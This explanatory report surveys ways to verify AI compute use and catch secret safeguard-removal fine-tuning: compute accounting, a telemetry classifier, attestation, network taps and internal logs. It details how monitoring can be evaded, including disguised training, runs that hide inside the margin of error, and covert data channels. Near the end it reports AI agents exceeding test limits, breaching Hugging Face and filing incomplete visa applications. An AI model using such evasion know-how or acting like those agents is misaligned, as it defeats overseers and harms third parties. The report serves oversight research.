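Shavit calculated how many inspections this would take if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. Having a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month would require 771 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s. A run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would require 24,300, because a smaller run leaves snapshots on fewer chips. Watching for 10²⁵-FLOP runs across ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

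The same snapshot rate would probably miss the short safeguard-removal run. That run takes 21 H100-hours, so it would leave 0.09 snapshots on average. Even if inspectors examined all 100,000 chips, they would have only an 8% chance of finding a snapshot of it. The thorough redo, which uses 256 chips for 3.4 days, would be easier to detect because it would leave a snapshot on about 74 of them. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need to examine about 3,100 of the 100,000 chips, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable.

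Snapshots might be better at catching the variant in use. Shavit suggests that chips could also record the weights during inference. A million copies running on 12,500 H100s would then produce about 1,250 snapshots a day, and a slice of altered weights would match no approved model. This would also work for a variant made by editing the weights directly, without training.

Several parts of the design were unsolved problems in 2023, and some still are. The verifier needs a test that a dishonest operator cannot pass with an invented transcript, and researchers have shown that some early tests can be defeated. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as testing whether a model has memorized the data it supposedly saw most recently, but note that experiments on these defenses have been limited. The chips would also need trustworthy built-in software, and many existing chips lack the security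 features for it.

### Power sensors instead of the chips' own records

Baker and colleagues later developed a form of compute accounting that does not require the verifier to trust the chips. Separate sensors measure the chips from outside, for example by recording their power use, and the verifier compares the readings with the declared jobs. Both sides can inspect the sensors, and operators can add them to existing data centers.

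No sensor can count operations directly. An AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the workload and how well engineers have tuned it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this problem.

The simplest is to assume that the operator used its chips efficiently. The verifier counts the hours in which the chips were active and checks how many of them the declared jobs explain:

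chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose a company honestly declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s that reached 40% of peak speed. The run took about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50% efficiency, it will calculate that the run needed only 5.6 million, and about 1.4 million chip-hours will wrongly look suspicious. Assuming too low an efficiency would instead leave room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help slower operators reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps pay them for the effort.

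Another option is to estimate a chip's operations by multiplying the energy it uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. But the number of operations per unit of energy changes with the type of arithmetic, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, the chips' throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Finally, the verifier could check that each job's power use over time matches the expected pattern. This requires a reliable prediction, either from a model of the chip or from running the same job on similar hardware.

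Measuring each chip separately reduces the errors, but it could require millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues conclude that checks from outside the chips are most suitable when a small fraction of undeclared computing does not matter much. That may be acceptable for pre-training, but removing safeguards requires only a small fraction of the computing.

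### What fits inside the margin of error

An uncertainty of 1% would be impressive, given how much chip efficiency varies. The table shows how much computing it could still leave unexplained over 90 days, for chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| Known H100s | Total computing, FLOP | 1% of the total, FLOP | Short removal runs that would fit | Thorough redos that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
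| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²² | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1.74 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 million | 1,800 |

The verifier would have to account for the work of 100,000 chips to within one part in ten million to notice one short run among them, or to within one part in 10,000 to notice the thorough redo.

In practice, many errors in the compute estimate affect all the chips in the same direction. A wrong assumption about efficiency, for example, does not average out, however long the verifier measures. If the estimate for each chip-hour were instead off by about 1% in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel out over 216 million chip-hours, and the uncertainty in the total would shrink to roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is well below the compute used in the thorough redo but still seven times that used in the short run.

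Accounting is much more useful against large projects. An operator that used 1% of 100,000 H100s would need about 40 years to match Grok 4's training run. If the verifier can keep its uncertainty about compute use to 1%, it can rule out a hidden run of that size on the chips it knows about. It cannot rule out every large model, since the same 1% could match DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months.

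Accounting also does not cover chips missing from the inventory, and it cannot detect a variant made without training, except perhaps through the computing needed to run it. A perfect match between the totals does not prove that every declared job was permissible.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to record hashes of everything that passes through. This approach does not depend on compute totals. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undisclosed work. It could help detect a weights file of one or two terabytes leaving the cluster, however little computing went into it. But the auditor would still have to pick the right hashes, and an executive who uses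 the variant inside the cluster would not need to send the weights out.

These methods can also support each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes a design that combines re-running declared work with resource accounting, physical monitoring and wiping the chips' memory. Its records are detailed enough to show which hardware ran each pass through a model, and when. However, Baker and colleagues caution that many verification technologies have yet to be built or tested against a serious opponent.

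### Recognizing training from a chip's readings

Training usually looks different from inference because it takes about three times as much computation, and therefore roughly three times as much energy, per token. During training, the chips also repeat the same steps and exchange results in a regular cycle.

A chip's average activity is not enough to distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. They therefore built a classifier (a program that sorts jobs into categories) that also uses changes in activity over time.

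Their classifier needs nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing between the chip and the rest of the computer. None of them reveals the model's weights or training data. The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. They report 162 workloads, though the counts in one of their tables add up to 149. The workloads included training, inference, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

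The classifier was 98.2% accurate at determining whether a chip was training from 30 seconds of readings at a time. It recognized 98.9% of training periods and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other periods. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on each type of chip that the researchers had left out when they built it.

These results depend partly on the mix of work. Well over half of the runs in the experiment were training, and 97.4% of the alarms were correct. If training made up only 1% of the half-minute periods in a data center, about three in four alarms would be false at the same error rates.

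Rahman and Tajdari also ran the more important test, which was whether the classifier still works when somebody tries to fool it. For five rounds, they disguised training jobs and then improved the classifier. To imitate an unfamiliar trick, they repeatedly left one of 20 families of disguise out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that family. When the disguised training ran on several chips at once, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. In the last round, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. The classifier did worst on light fine-tuning on single chips.

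That weakness matters more here than the strong average result, because removing safeguards may take only light fine-tuning. But after training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. An evader would have to keep finding new disguises and might not know which ones the verifier had already seen.

The tests also do not show how well the classifier would work in a frontier data center. The largest test used eight chips in one machine, and the largest model the researchers trained had 70 billion parameters. They did not test chips from other manufacturers or systems serving many users at once. Training on more chips could be easier to recognize because the chips have to exchange more data, but an eight-chip experiment cannot establish this.

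These figures assume that the operator cannot switch off, replace or forge the readings. This is reasonable for a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, which controls the underlying machines. An operator that owns its chips controls all the software on them, so the verifier would need special hardware protections to trust the readings.

*Detecting ML Training Under Untrusted Host and Device via Timing and Memory Observables* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that neither the computer nor its AI chip can be trusted. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method builds its own signals from timing and memory measurements that should survive tampering, instead of accepting the usual readings. That assumption is closer to the situation of a verifier facing a hostile state. The two approaches are complementary, and the high accuracy of one is not evidence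 that the other works.

A separate power meter offers another check. Rahman and Tajdari put one on a desktop computer and compared its readings with the chip's own for 49 workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. Under several of the disguises it used 180–230 watts, because hiding the training kept other parts of the computer busy. The chip's readings did not include this extra power.

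### Runs split among cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips could divide a large run among several accounts or companies so that each part stays below a reporting limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this with breaking up a bank transfer to avoid money-laundering checks. They propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, record the main features of each job, and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator so that someone could add up the parts.

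The proposal assumes that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. If splitting the run to avoid detection stretches it to three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the problem effectively solved, because the model would no longer be at the frontier. The cloud companies would also have to recognize training, and Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as a way to do this.

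On these assumptions, Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. Cloud companies already collect most of the necessary information, although sharing it across borders would take political agreement. The argument is persuasive for pre-training in rented data centers, but it has little bearing on safeguard removal, because nobody needs to split a job that is already far below every reporting limit. It also does not apply to a company or state that owns all the chips it needs.

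### False alarms and correct ones

Suppose a laboratory runs inference on 50,000 of its 100,000 chips. If the verifier judges each half-minute of each chip's activity separately, it makes 144 million judgments a day about the inference chips. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, about 4.4 million of them would be wrong.

A sensible verifier would wait for several alarms in a row. Ten consecutive false alarms on one chip would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but a job that resembles training for half a minute will probably still resemble it five minutes later. The verifier therefore needs to know how often whole jobs cause false alarms, which the 3.06% figure does not measure.

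Even a classifier that identifies training without error would not show what the training was for. Suppose that over 90 days the laboratory runs 5,000 legitimate fine-tuning jobs and one secret job that removes a model's safeguards. The verifier would receive 5,001 correct alarms, and the chance that any given alarm came from the secret job would be 0.02%.

Comparing the alarms with the laboratory's declarations makes them much more useful. If 1% of the legitimate jobs have missing or faulty records, 50 of them will not match any declaration. An undeclared removal job would bring the total for investigators to check to 51, a manageable number. For small jobs, this could work far better than comparing total computation, because the verifier is looking for an unexplained job, and its size hardly matters. However, the classifier still has to detect the job, and it is least reliable for light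 fine-tuning.

The comparison fails if someone declared the job as a safety test, because the alarm then matches a declaration and re-running the job finds nothing wrong. *TRACE artifact*, a public collection of code and specifications for auditing data centers, distinguishes the tasks of detecting a large training run, ruling one out, and attributing one.

Because alarms are ambiguous, the two sides need to agree in advance on how to respond to one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing a system to find its typical false alarms and setting out steps of increasing disclosure, which end with the alarm being attributed to either technical error or malice. It cites the mistaken assessment of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting too quickly on unclear technical signs. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification,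 followed by a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. If these do not settle the matter, the verifier could demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties.

### The three cases

In Case A, accounting has almost no chance of exposing the short run. For a company with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 1% uncertainty in the accounting could hide 1.8 million such runs every 90 days. Classification has a better chance on chips that the company uses only to serve customers, where any training would be unusual. Training is expected on research chips, so an alarm there is useful only if the verifier has a reliable list of declared jobs. Sending alarms to someone outside the company, whom its executives have no authority over, would also help.

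In Case B, the verifier's job is easier because the cluster is small. If the agency has declared 1,000 H100s, a 1% uncertainty in their compute over 90 days is about the size of the thorough redo. The short run is still a thousand times smaller, but it might show up in the chips' readings if the agency has said that the cluster is only for inference. It would take 75 seconds on all 1,000 chips, which is long enough for the classifier, since it was nearly as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. The classifier would also raise about 88,000 false alarms a day, each for a half-minute of readings, although training that started on every chip at once would look different from scattered errors. Both methods depend on the agency accepting monitors that it cannot tamper with. If it refuses, or keeps the cluster off the inventory, the verifier has no data for either method.

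Both methods are most likely to work in Case C, provided that the state uses known chips. An operator with 100,000 H100s could not pass off a run the size of Grok 4's as a measurement error. If better algorithms reduced the requirement to about 3,700 chips, the run would still use 3.7% of the cluster. A verifier with a 1% uncertainty should notice the gap, but one with a 5% uncertainty might not.

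A state that wants to hide a training run has reason to use chips the verifier does not know about, so a complete inventory matters more than precise sensors. Shavit proposed tracking AI chips from the factory onward and holding the last known owner responsible for any that disappear. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so counting new chips may be feasible. Finding chips already sold is harder. An inventory that missed 1% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025 would miss 150,000, more than enough to repeat Grok 4's training run.

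## Hardware attestation of models and workloads

Attestation can identify the model a chip was working on, while compute totals and power readings can show only that the chip was busy, and sometimes that it was training. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software or model it is running, and a verifier can check it remotely without taking the operator's word.

Attestation overlaps with compute accounting, encryption and logging, which data centers already do. Compute accounting measures total usage, whereas an attestation identifies a particular job. Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but it hides a secret variant just as well as an approved model. Operators can edit ordinary logs because they control the logging software, but they are not supposed to be able to forge the signature on an attestation.

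Most attestation takes place in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), this environment protects code and data even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine's software.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a machine is running a registered model. Details vary between systems, but the exchange would go roughly like this:

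1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the first program it loads. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the operating system.
3. The system hashes the AI software and the weights.
4. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
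5. The hardware signs a reply containing the random number and the hashes. An old reply would contain the wrong number, so the operator can't reuse one.
6. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the registered values.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on protected hardware, adds a separate service that releases decryption keys only after the hashes pass the check. Until then, any weights on the machine stay encrypted and unusable.

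*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Weights usually arrive later, as data, so the approved software has to hash them itself and either record or reject an unfamiliar file. If the regulator has approved a program that will load any weights it is given, a valid attestation proves only that the program is genuine.

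The comparison also shows only whether the weights are identical. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, and the new hash can't be used to work out what changed. A copy compressed to save money therefore fails the check in the same way as one with its refusals removed.

### Proving that nothing else ran

A valid reply to an attestation request proves that an approved model was on a particular chip at a particular time. Ruling out a secret variant requires showing that the operator ran nothing else, on that chip or anywhere else, and no number of valid replies can show this. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the same point about trusted execution environments, which make records harder to falsify but don't stop a developer from using other software.

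Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s and enrolls 990 of them, which means giving the verifier their public keys and letting it challenge the chips. All 990 send valid replies for 90 days. The other ten could complete the short removal run, which takes 21 H100-hours, in about two hours.

To support the negative claim, the verifier first needs every chip enrolled, which means it needs a complete list of chips. It also needs continuous coverage, because a chip could run something else between challenges. If each chip receives challenges at random moments, the number that arrive during a secret run depends on the run's chip-hours:

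expected challenges = chip-hours × challenges per chip per hour

At one challenge per chip per day, the short run would face 0.89 challenges on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.89), or about 59%. At one per hour, a challenge during the run would be almost certain. But the timing has to be random for each chip, because if the verifier challenged all the chips together once an hour, a five-minute run would have an 11 in 12 chance of avoiding the challenge. A protected list of everything loaded since the previous challenge would remove this problem.

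Even continuous coverage might not reveal a second job running alongside the approved one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether electrical readings can expose training hidden this way.

Finally, the verifier has to limit the data leaving the site, since someone could otherwise copy a variant made on enrolled chips to unmonitored ones. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hidden communication can realistically be pushed below kilobits per second, but eliminating it is much harder. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte weights file would take about 250 years to transfer. But the same channel could carry about 31 tokens of text per second, faster than most people read. A limit that keeps the weights on site could therefore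 still let a few people elsewhere use the variant.

Cankaya also describes a more direct way to prove that a machine isn't storing a secret model. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it had no room to store anything else. Clearing a group of machines this way would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. The verifier must also rule out help from a neighboring machine, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can do this over a data center network.

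### Confidential computing on current chips

Nvidia already sells attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. The system encrypts data traveling between the main processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another. It releases the keys only after attestation succeeds.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection slowed one machine with eight Nvidia B200s by running the same jobs with it on and off. With well-configured software, serving a model was about 1–3% slower. Training was 10–13% slower in a standard 16-bit number format, and 24% slower in one test with an 8-bit format, because the chips have to encrypt the results they exchange. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

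Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might ordinarily accept 1–2% in extra costs, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if leadership strongly supported the project. By these estimates, a regulator could probably require attestation for serving models, but attestation for training would need stronger support from leadership.

Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 TB of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Existing products could therefore attest which model a machine is serving, if its software hashes the weights. Large training runs are harder to attest because, when confidential computing is on, the chips can't exchange data directly with the network card, so traffic between machines has to take a slower route.

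Confidential computing is expanding to protect larger systems. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia says confidential computing covers the whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling the rack in the second half of the year. A cluster of 100,000 of these AI chips would still have about 1,400 racks, and a verifier would need proof of how the racks worked together.

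*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation needs more research and development before governments can rely on it for AI chips. One reason it gives is that confidential computing did not yet support several AI chips at once. The eight-chip tests have since shown that it can, but there is still a larger gap between running it on one rack and running it across a frontier cluster.

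Confidential computing can also make a secret variant harder to find. It disables some detailed performance measurements that could leak protected data, and it prevents the cloud company from reading a customer's weights or prompts. If the company doesn't require an attestation of the model, it may know less about what its customers are doing than it would without confidential computing.

### Adding a second processor

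Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a separate processor to monitor each AI chip or group of chips. Petrie and Aarne describe two main parts: a "guarantee processor" that checks the work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or disables the chip when someone opens it. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the added hardware.

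The AI software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor would recalculate random parts of the results. It could then sign a certificate that the job obeyed a rule, without revealing the weights. One proposed use is to count all the operations that contributed to a model, across many chips. The count would miss the short removal run, but the system could also record hashes of data from outside. Its records might then show that a job loaded a registered model and produced a new file of the same size, which would be much more useful to an investigator than the count.

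FlexHEG exists mostly as a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, but it is far short of the full system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion report, describes its proposed mechanisms as rough sketches that may not all be practical.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built FlexHEG into new chips, these would replace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the work began. Older chips would remain good enough for removing safeguards long after that. Retrofitting would be faster, and the most promising place to add the hardware is the network card, which already handles the data that chips exchange with other machines. Deployment might take two to four years with $10–100 million and few problems fitting the hardware into existing data centers.

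### Network taps and MIRI's retrofit design

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps, so the basic technology is mature. A tap in an AI data center could check the work of chips without trustworthy security features. However, Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

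Cankaya proposes a system built around taps. For inference, the operator would divide its chips into groups as small as a few hundred, each connected to the outside only through monitored cables. As in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, the taps record hashes, and the verifier later picks some to check. The operator then feeds the matching data into an isolated set of at least three small clusters inside its own building, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Every cluster repeats the work, and the system releases a result only if they all agree.

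This could catch a variant in use, because its answers would differ from the registered model's. Heavy use would be much easier to detect than light use. If the verifier reran the computation for one answer in 10,000, it would have a 95% chance of checking at least one of the variant's answers if there were 30,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were 100.

The tap would capture only part of the training, because the short removal run could fit on 256 chips inside one group. It would record the training data going in and any weights coming out, but not the calculations in between. To monitor training more closely, the verifier would have to tap the much faster connections between chips or monitor a larger group as one unit.

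Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months of an agreement. In principle, engineers could build it from parts already on sale. But nobody has built the full system, and some parts need further work. For example, the proposed filter for removing hidden signals from network traffic doesn't yet exist in the tamper-resistant form that a treaty would probably need, and engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at the fastest connection speeds.

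### Proof-of-learning

In proof-of-learning, a developer tries to prove that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights. The verifier checks this by repeating parts of the process, as with Shavit's training transcripts.

Repeating a calculation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same answer. Chips round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can slightly change the total, and small differences can grow during training. The verifier could accept results that are close enough, but this gives a dishonest developer some room to invent a transcript. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the developer records details such as the chip model, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. Exact repetition still would not show whether the training data or code was designed to fool the check, which Baker and colleagues list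 as an unsolved problem.

Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on ways to use trusted hardware to sign records of the software and data used in training. But many older AI chips lack a trusted execution environment, and training a large model entirely on a CPU that has one is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a method that instead keeps the model's state on the trusted CPU, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI chip, and checks a random sample of the results.

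Even a perfect proof of learning would verify only the training run it covers, so it could not rule out others. A developer could truthfully prove how it trained its public model, including its refusal training, without disclosing a second version.

| Design | State in 2026 | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing in one machine | Product | Which software the machine is running and, with suitable software, which weights |
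| Confidential computing across a rack | New product | The same for 72 connected chips |
| FlexHEG | Paper design with a limited prototype | Whether a monitored chip's work obeyed a rule |
| Network taps | Product for ordinary networks; AI versions under test | What data entered and left a group of chips |
| MIRI's retrofit system | Paper design using many existing parts | Whether sampled work came from a registered model |
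| Proof-of-learning | Research method | Whether the declared training produced the declared weights |

### Can the verifier trust the hardware?

An operator has physical access to its own machines for years. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers published physical attacks on trusted hardware in 2025 and 2026. Defenders can add seals, cameras, guards and inspections. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that tampering with a large share of a data center's chips would be hard to hide. But removing safeguards might require only a few chips.

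The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which could leave a secret weakness in the chip or sign false certificates. An American regulator checking an American company might accept Nvidia's word, but China would have good reason not to. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design, comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, and having processors from three manufacturers vote on each decision. Cankaya is more pessimistic, noting that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design therefore lets each side rely on its own computers. The only parts both must trust are simple ones they can inspect, such as the glass splitters that copy light signals.

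Developers also worry about trade secrets. A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, but somebody has to examine a model before registering its hash, and rerunning its work to check it requires access to the weights and users' prompts. Keeping the checks inside the operator's building and releasing only a short result reduces the risk of leaks. CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation from nuclear warheads, similarly shows inspectors only whether a warhead passed. Mathematical proofs that hide the model might eventually replace the shared computers, but they are slow. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took more than 13 minutes on one AI chip.

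These methods work only if the hardware's owner agrees to them or a government can compel their use. Nobody can attach a tap to a secret cluster from abroad, and an operator can leave confidential computing switched off. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as inspectors sometimes do in nuclear non-proliferation. A stronger option would be chips that stop working unless their license is regularly renewed. This would give whoever issues the licenses a lot of power, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

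### An unregistered copy on two clusters

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a registered model to remove its refusals and loads the new copy onto an enrolled cluster that only serves customers. The attested software calculates a hash of the copy, which matches no registered model. If the software needs outside approval to load a model, the copy never runs. Otherwise, the next signed reply includes the unfamiliar hash, and the verifier learns which machine loaded the copy and roughly when. The operator might say the copy is a compressed version or an update awaiting registration. The verifier could then ask to test the copy with high-risk prompts, which should quickly reveal a complete loss of refusals.

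A research cluster would be much harder to monitor. If 5,000 fine-tuning jobs each save 20 checkpoints in 90 days, they produce 100,000 new hashes. The developer would have to register these automatically, and the secret copy's hash would be registered with the rest. In Case A, the executives could also have someone register the secret copy as a helpful-only model for safety tests. The attestation would be valid, but it would leave a record that the executives could not easily change later, provided that someone outside the company kept a copy of that record.

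If the same file is on a cluster that nobody has enrolled, no verifier requests an attestation, even though the chips might be able to produce an accurate one. Enrolled chips elsewhere can continue to send valid replies. A missing reply is evidence only if the verifier knows that the chip exists. The cluster is likely to be unenrolled in Case C, and in Case B if the agency keeps it secret.

Attestation could still make theft harder in Case B. If the developer encrypts its stored weights and releases the key only to enrolled machines, a thief who copies the file can't use it on another cluster without also getting the key. But an agency that obtains the weights by contract or legal order can ask for the key as well.

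## Approval of training jobs and logs of weight access inside developers

Signed hardware records can show which weights a machine loaded, but not who asked for them or why. A developer's own paperwork and computer logs can come closer to showing that. Most of these already exist because engineers need them to share chips, trace faults and protect the weights from theft. They are most useful in Case A, where executives have an unrestricted variant made on the company's own cluster, but the same executives have authority over the people who keep the records.

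### A training job's path through a company

Companies organize this work differently, but a fine-tuning job typically passes through most of the steps below. The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips.

| Step | Record it can leave | Who can usually read it | Who could usually alter or erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A written request with a stated purpose | The team and its managers | Administrators of the request system |
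| Approval | Who agreed, when, and on what conditions | The team and security staff | Administrators of the approval system |
| Scheduler entry | Account, job name, number of chips, start and end times | Many engineers | Cluster administrators |
| Data | Which files the job read | The team and data engineers | Storage administrators |
| Checkpoint | New weights files, with times and owners | The team and cluster staff | The team and storage administrators |
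| Storage | Each later reading or copying of the weights | Security staff | Administrators of the security logs |
| Release | Test results, sign-offs and public documents | Most of the company, and partly the public | Nobody completely, once copies are outside |

Job size matters much less for these records than for measurements of electricity or total computation, because the scheduler would list even the short removal run as its own job, just like a month-long run. However, a secret variant never reaches the release step, which far more people see than any other step. If somebody takes an existing helpful-only model instead of training a new one, the first five records date from a legitimate project, and only the storage log contains new evidence.

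In Case B, these records can at best show the weights leaving the company, through either an approved transfer or an unusual burst of copying. In Case C, there is no outside developer whose records anyone could check.

### Four controls

Two-person approval requires a second authorized person to agree before anyone can start a sensitive job or open the weights. That person can block the request and also knows that it was made. Least privilege gives each employee and program only the access that their work requires, so someone who designs a chatbot's interface can't copy the model behind it.

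Weight-access logging records each time an account reads, copies, moves or decrypts a weights file, including when someone loads or copies a variant made long ago for a legitimate reason. The log doesn't show why the person wanted the file.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to such records visible. Usually each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the text of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and H is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries, its hash changes, and so do the 9,500 hashes after it.

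This catches a careless edit, but whoever owns the log could recalculate the hashes. To guard against that, the company can give someone else a copy of the latest hash, for example by sending one to an outside party every midnight. If the company then rewrites an old entry, its log will no longer match the outside party's copy. At 32 bytes each, a year of hashes takes up about 12 kilobytes and reveals practically nothing about the entries.

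The outside party still needs the right to inspect the log, because it can't check a hash without the entries. Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or correct an entry that was false when it was written.

### Security against thieves

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organization RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

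| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Their recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and planning for disloyal employees.

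Developers have adopted parts of this. When Anthropic introduced its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If the limit were one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte weights file would take more than 11 days to leave. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covers, and it has since rewritten the policy behind it. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* pair dangerous-capability thresholds with RAND's security levels. OpenAI's 2026 controls on Astra, described earlier, include encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of internal work with tools.

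RAND's levels measure resistance to theft. An executive who orders staff to open the weights isn't stealing them in the ordinary sense, so a company could reach level 5 and remain poorly protected in Case A. Some of the measures might even make things worse. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk of theft but also the number of potential witnesses. Forethought warns that executives could demand exclusive access to the best models on security grounds, which would sound reasonable in a company that takes theft seriously.

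### How soon developers notice

An attack in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a developer recognizes what has happened on its own systems. Attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI identified its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) as the likely source.

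Outsiders also found other problems. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The October article described the case as recently reported, which doesn't show when Anthropic itself noticed.

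The delay for a secret training run could be much longer than the four or nine days in these incidents. The incidents reached other organizations' computers, so somebody outside had a reason to investigate, and the developers' leaders presumably wanted to know what had happened. A job that removes safeguards has no immediate victim, and if its organizers are careful about who sees it, nobody might look at all.

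In February 2025, users found that the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had circumvented its review process and changed the instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

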